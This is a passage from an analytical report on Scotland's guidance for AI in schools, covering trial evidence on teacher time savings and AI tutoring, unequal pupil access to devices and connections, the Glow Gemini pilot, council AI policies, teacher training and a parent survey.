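The researchers didn't watch lessons or read the materials, so they can't say why. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat the AI's work as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged. If he is right, the Scottish rule that teachers must review AI output is sensible, but the teachers who most need to follow it may be the least able to improve the output. Those teachers would need help from colleagues, and probably time to get it.

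The comparison was also less clear because the other teachers could use any AI tools they liked. It doesn't show that teachers lost skills. To test that, researchers would have to take the assistant away and see whether the teachers then planned worse lessons than they did before they had it.

### Time saved and the working week

A decent, though old, trial supports the claim that AI saves teachers time. The Education Endowment Foundation's 2024 trial, *Teachers using ChatGPT*, involved 259 teachers in 68 English secondary schools. One group planned lessons using ChatGPT and a guide to using it effectively, while the other avoided generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week preparing science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, compared with 82 minutes for the other group, a saving of 31 per cent (NFER, which evaluated the trial).

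The saving of about 25 minutes a week is useful but small, at just over 1 per cent of Scottish teachers' contractual 35 hours. It could be larger if AI helped with every class. A teacher who spent five hours a week on planning and saved 31 per cent would gain about an hour and a half. But most teachers in the trial used ChatGPT for only part of their timetable, so nobody knows whether the same percentage saving would apply to all of it.

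Saving time on one task also doesn't necessarily reduce a teacher's total workload. According to NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, teachers typically put the time they saved into other planning or teaching tasks, or used it to reduce their overall workload. A teacher who spends the saved time making a better worksheet has done something worthwhile, but she still works the same hours. To test the claim about workload properly, researchers would have to record all of a teacher's working hours for several weeks.

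In the trial by Google and Eedi, 14 of the 17 human tutors said the most useful thing about the AI was that they could support several pupils at once. That could reduce the pressure on tutors, but employers could also take the benefit by giving them more pupils.

Newer figures show that teachers use AI more, but do not show that it reduces their work. *Using AI in schools* (Hallahan, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of teachers on the survey app Teacher Tapp had used AI for work in the past week, and 11 per cent had never used it. Those who use it every week presumably find it helpful, but some may spend longer correcting it than they think. Sungu, who uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, says it is "not a time saver" once he has fixed the examples and numbers.

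The Scottish guidance adds some work. A teacher should go through a checklist, check what the AI has written and tell people that she used it. These precautions are reasonable, but they use up some of the 25 minutes. She might be quicker writing a five-question quiz herself.

### Which rules the evidence supports

The evidence mostly supports the Scottish Government's insistence that teachers should lead. The gains were clearest where teachers or instructors planned how their classes would use AI, while optional AI tutors had small or doubtful effects. However, this compares different tools in different countries. A better test would give the same tutor to two sets of classes and have teachers plan lessons around it in only one. The gains are also not large or certain enough to give a council good grounds for overriding teachers who decline to use AI.

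The evidence for tools that don't give pupils the answer is also fairly good, because Bastani and colleagues compared them directly with tools that do. The Scottish Government tells pupils not to let AI do their work, but relies mainly on their self-restraint. The checklist has six questions about teaching, but none covers whether the tool will simply give pupils the answer. Adding that question probably has more evidence behind it than any other change officials could make to the checklist.

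Pupils shouldn't always have to struggle alone before using AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first. However, the students were rewarded for doing well in the exam, which gave them more reason to learn the material than a 13-year-old who wants to finish her homework has.

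There is very little evidence on young children. The pupils in the main school trials were all about 11 or older, and nearly all were learning maths. None of those trials tested a literacy tutor like the one in the checklist's example. Oreopoulos and Low mention one study of a literacy platform in American elementary schools. Children used it for only minutes a week, and when human tutors encouraged them, they used it more but didn't learn more.

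Long-term effects are just as uncertain. Most of the trials lasted a few weeks or months. Even with two years of data, Oreopoulos and Low couldn't tell whether the first year's gains had lasted through the summer holiday. A child who starts with an AI tutor in Primary 4 could use one for ten years, and no researcher has yet followed pupils for that long.

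## Equal access and what councils have done

Some pupils can gain more than others from the same AI tool, as happened in the Sierra Leone trial. Under the equity guardrail, schools should try to prevent this, but they depend on councils and the government for devices, internet connections and approved software.

### Equal access and equitable outcomes

The guidance uses the word "equity" without formally defining it. The Scottish Government comes closest to a definition in the section on ethics, where it writes that AI systems should be "equally accessible" and "provide equitable outcomes" for all groups of pupils.

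Equal access means that every pupil can use the tool. "Equitable outcomes" is harder to define, but presumably means that a pupil's family income, address, language or disability shouldn't determine how much she learns. If a council gives all 28 children in a class the same AI reading tutor on identical tablets, they have equal access. But if the tutor can't recognise the speech of a boy who stammers, he will learn less than the others until the school gives him something different, such as time with an adult.

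Under the guardrail, schools should make sure all pupils have "the means to participate equitably". In its impact assessment, the Scottish Government replaces "equitably" with "equally". Equal means would be easier to check, but they wouldn't help the boy, who already has the same tablet as everyone else.

The assessment also covers eight wellbeing indicators that Scottish public bodies use for children. One of them, "Included", is about helping children overcome social, educational, physical and economic inequalities. The Scottish Government marked it "N/A", which is odd because the guidance has a guardrail on equity.

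### Devices, connections and support needs

Ten of Scotland's 32 councils, including Glasgow, Edinburgh, Highland and Scottish Borders, give every secondary pupil a device, as far as the Scottish Government knows. *Local Authorities who provide 1:1 devices for secondary school pupils* (2026), the government's reply to a freedom of information request, lists the ten, but officials said in it that they held no detailed central information. The government asks schools to allow for unequal access but does not know in detail how unequal it is.

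Pupils also need a reliable internet connection. The Scottish Government's *Online learning provision*, a review of online teaching, reports that some schools, particularly in rural and remote areas, have problems with bandwidth and unstable networks. These problems are worst when many pupils stream video at once. A text chatbot needs much less bandwidth, so a rural class could probably use one together but might struggle if every pupil generated videos.

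Schools without enough devices have fallen back on pupils' phones, but this is becoming less practical. In 2026 the Scottish Government urged schools to ban phones during teaching time "as a minimum", ahead of a change in the law. In a survey by the parents' organisation Connect (2026), about a third of parents said their child used a phone in school for learning, such as researching a topic. Connect wants the government to make sure these pupils have another device, and to assess the risk of digital exclusion.

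Many pupils also have additional support needs, the Scottish term for anything that means a child needs extra help at school, from dyslexia to a bereavement. The EIS says 43 per cent of pupils have an identified need, or about 12 in a class of 28. AI may help some of them a great deal, but the children and young people who discussed education reform with the government in 2025 wanted this group to have a blend of digital and offline tools. Replacing a support assistant with a chatbot would leave out the offline part.

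The guardrail's point about Gaelic matters most in the first years of primary school, when Gaelic-medium pupils do almost all their learning in the language. A reading tutor that works only in English would interrupt that immersion. The Centre for Teaching Excellence, a government-funded research body, has a base for Gaelic education on Skye, according to Education Business' *Centre for Teaching Excellence opens in Scotland* (2025). The Skye base would be well placed to test how well the approved tools handle Gaelic, so that each school doesn't have to.

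### What pupils can use through Glow

In March 2026, only staff could use Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for studying documents, in Glow. Some pupils had Adobe Express, a design program with AI image tools, because their councils had opted in (Scottish Government). Falkirk Council (2026), for instance, gives it to every pupil and teacher.

In August 2026 Education Scotland began a six-month pilot of Gemini with pupils. According to *Gemini Education with Learners Pilot*, on the Glow Connect help site, Aberdeenshire and South Lanarkshire volunteered. Education Scotland's *Artificial intelligence tools in schools* (2026), a web page for parents updated on 7 September, gives the number of councils as three but doesn't name them. So pupils in at least 29 council areas still can't use Gemini through Glow. Neither of the two named councils is among the ten known to provide a device for each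 secondary pupil, so some of their pupils may have an account but no device to use it on at home.

All pupils in the pilot areas have access, but only a small number of them and their teachers take part in the classroom work. Education Scotland says children should use AI tools only after clear instruction. Most pupils with access will either get that instruction from teachers outside the pilot or not get it at all.

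The safeguards are better than those on a free personal account. Google shows no advertisements, does not train its models on what pupils type, and restricts some features by age. A mode called Guided Learning asks questions and gives steps instead of the answer. This kind of tool did the least harm to test results in the Turkish trial. However, pupils have to select the mode from a menu, according to Glow Connect's *Gemini Education and NotebookLM for Learners*, and a pupil who wants to finish her homework quickly has no reason to choose it.

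Education Scotland is too positive about some uses of AI. It tells parents that everything generated by NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook, is "accurate" because the tool works from material that pupils upload, but its output can still misrepresent a good source. Education Scotland also suggests that older pupils ask Gemini to "Check my grammar and tone", which is fine for classwork but could be malpractice in the Higher English portfolio.

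The results will inform the decision on whether other pupils get access, so it matters how Education Scotland judges them. The pilot follows the same process as an earlier one for staff in Argyll and Bute and Clackmannanshire, where the team relied heavily on 30 volunteer "champions" (Glow Connect's *Google Gemini Pilot Report, February 2025* (2025)). Their feedback was positive, though volunteers tend to be keen, and Gemini became a standard service for staff. The new pilot's aims include helping pupils with additional support needs, but not finding out who can use Gemini at home or how well it works in Gaelic. Education Scotland could still compare how often pupils from richer and poorer areas sign in during the evening.

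*Back to School with Glow, August 2026* (Glow Connect, 2026) lists Canva, another design program, as a new service that councils can opt into, and Microsoft's Copilot Notebooks for staff. In the United States, Google made Gemini available to school pupils of all ages that same month, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). One American educator, whose students nearly all had it on their phones anyway, told Education Week (2026): "It's not who has AI. It's who is learning to use AI." That is broadly right for teenagers with their own phones, but less so for pupils who have to share one.

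### Homework when some pupils pay for AI

Suppose a modern studies teacher asks her class of 28 to write an essay at home on the voting age, get an AI tool to argue against it, and then improve the essay. Six pupils or their parents pay for a strong model, four pupils share a phone with their families, and the others use free versions.

None of the Scottish Government's six questions about teaching covers whether every pupil can take part. The fourth is whether the council has approved the tool, and a pupil's own subscription is very unlikely to qualify. Outside the pilot areas, a teacher can't set homework that needs a chatbot unless her council has approved some other chatbot for pupils. The approval rule is mostly about safety and data, but it also prevents the most unequal version of this homework, in which pupils rely on their own subscriptions.

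It doesn't stop pupils from using AI on their own. If she sets an ordinary essay instead, the six can still ask their chatbots for comments on a draft, and will probably get better comments than their classmates. The guidance accepts this use. Banning AI from the homework would not help much, because she couldn't enforce a ban, and pupils who obeyed it would fall further behind those who didn't.

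How much this matters depends on what she does with the essays. If the marks help decide who takes Higher modern studies, the six have bought an advantage. She can remove most of it by having the class write the assessed essay in school, under supervision. If the homework is only practice, the advantage is less certain. A pupil who uses a strong model to find weaknesses in his argument will probably learn from it, but one who lets it write the essay may learn less than the girl with no phone.

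In a pilot area, the teacher could set the original task with Gemini, and every pupil would have the same model. But the four pupils would still have to do it on a shared phone, perhaps for 20 minutes after their parents had finished with it. They would have access to Gemini, but hardly "the means to participate equitably". A lunchtime session in the computer room would help, though an after-school homework club would help less in a rural area, where pupils may have to catch the only bus home.

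The best solution is probably to set homework that doesn't require pupils to use AI. The teacher could have an approved tool criticise a sample essay, print the result, and ask all 28 pupils to decide at home which criticisms are fair. They wouldn't need a device, and the task follows the government's suggestion that pupils analyse what AI has written. They wouldn't practise writing prompts, but they could do that together in class.

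### Council policies

No one has published a count of councils that have written or revised an AI policy since March, and the available examples differ a lot.

Scottish Borders already had rules for each stage of school, in *Using AI with Learners*:

| Stage | Approximate ages | How pupils use AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery to Primary 3 | 3 to 7 | They watch the teacher use it | The teacher shows how AI writes a story starter |
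| Primary 4 to 7 | 8 to 11 | With guidance and supervision | Comparing an AI answer with a trusted source |
| Secondary 1 to 3 | 12 to 14 | Independently, with support | Looking for bias and misinformation |
| Secondary 4 to 6 | 15 to 17 | Independently, within the assessment rules | Making practice questions and study plans |

Scottish Borders Council's rules give teachers advice by age, which the national list of acceptable uses lacks. For example, Primary 2 pupils shouldn't type into a chatbot themselves. The rules barely cover equal access, though the council gives every secondary pupil a device.

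The rules are also stricter on data. Pupils and staff must never enter personal data into AI tools, and Falkirk Council's *AI in Education* similarly allows only information that is already public. A teacher in either council who wanted to use AI to analyse her pupils' progress, which the national guidance allows, would presumably need an exception from the council.

The Borders rules are older than the national guidance. Scottish Borders Council's *Policies & Documentation*, a list of policy documents, dates from 2 March 2026 or earlier. In September the list, by then called *Guidelines & Documentation*, included advice from the English and Welsh governments but not the Scottish guidance. The omission may be an oversight, since the council's rules fit the guardrails fairly well, but a teacher who relied on the list would not learn that the Scottish guidance existed.

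City of Edinburgh Council (2026) approved a generative AI policy for employees, councillors and contractors on 10 March, two weeks before the national guidance came out. The council said it would cover pupils' use in schools separately. Edinburgh's secondary pupils all have devices, so they need rules at least as much as pupils in the Borders do. The council reviews the policy every year and could take the national guidance into account by March 2027.

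### Training and curriculum reform

The University of Edinburgh announced in February that its school of education would host the Digital Education and AI Hub, which Gilruth mentioned in her foreword, as part of the Centre for Teaching Excellence (*Digital Education and AI Hub*, 2026). In March the hub offered two free, hour-long online sessions on teaching pupils about AI, one for primary teachers and one for secondary teachers, according to the Centre for Teaching Excellence's *An Introduction to Practitioner Enquiry at the Strathclyde Hub*. Both began at 4pm, after most schools had finished for the day, and took place about a week before the guidance came out. The hub has also worked with the government and Education Scotland on a curriculum framework for AI and a set of lesson materials.

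Some councils run their own training. By March, Renfrewshire had held six sessions for its "AI Champion Educators", and McDowall (2026) posted the recordings with a guide to Gemini and NotebookLM. Nobody has published figures on how many of Scotland's teachers have had any AI training. Head teachers have also begun to organise. In *How can AI align with Scottish schools' values?* (Tes, 2026), Stuart Caddell, head of Gairloch High School in the Highlands, described a new network, AICE.scot, due to launch in June. He complained that people who market themselves as AI experts often have little to say about equity or data protection.

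The government expects AI to become a more regular part of lessons as it revises the curriculum. In September the EIS said the government's plans for this needed clarifying, and asked for protected time for teachers to work on them. Màiri McAllan, the Education Secretary, appears to have made no specific commitment on AI in schools. In its response to her statement to parliament that month, the EIS welcomed promises on workload and additional support needs but mentioned none on AI.

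The Scottish Government has set no date for its promised review of the guidance. At least one answer in it already needs correcting, the one that says only staff can use Gemini through Glow. The end of the pilot in January 2027 would be a sensible time for the review. Glow's contracts end in 2028, and the Scottish Government planned to agree on a replacement with councils during 2026. Glow costs about £6.1 million a year for some 530,000 users, or roughly £11.50 each. If the new platform includes AI for all pupils, the government will have to decide whether to pay for devices and connections as well.

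### What parents have noticed

Connect surveyed 1,029 parents and carers between 4 September and 5 October 2026, about six months after the guidance came out. Only 16 per cent said their child used AI for schoolwork. Most of those who answered a question about AI lessons didn't know whether their child's school provided any. Either many schools had little to tell parents about AI, or the information hadn't reached them.

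The 16 per cent is far below the two-thirds of school pupils who had used generative AI in the SQA's 2025 survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Connect included parents of nursery and primary children and asked only about schoolwork. Some parents probably also don't know whether their teenagers use AI.

Of the parents surveyed, 56 per cent felt negative about AI in schools, although 58 per cent felt positive about educational technology in general. The survey was mainly about mobile phones, and 43 per cent of the responses came from Edinburgh and Aberdeenshire, so it is at best a rough guide to national opinion.

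There are no national figures on how many schools have agreed an approach to AI, how many teachers use the checklist, or how many pupils use AI in class. Without them, nobody can tell whether the guidance has made access more equal. Education Scotland could provide some of these figures fairly easily, because pupils in the pilot sign in to Gemini through Glow.
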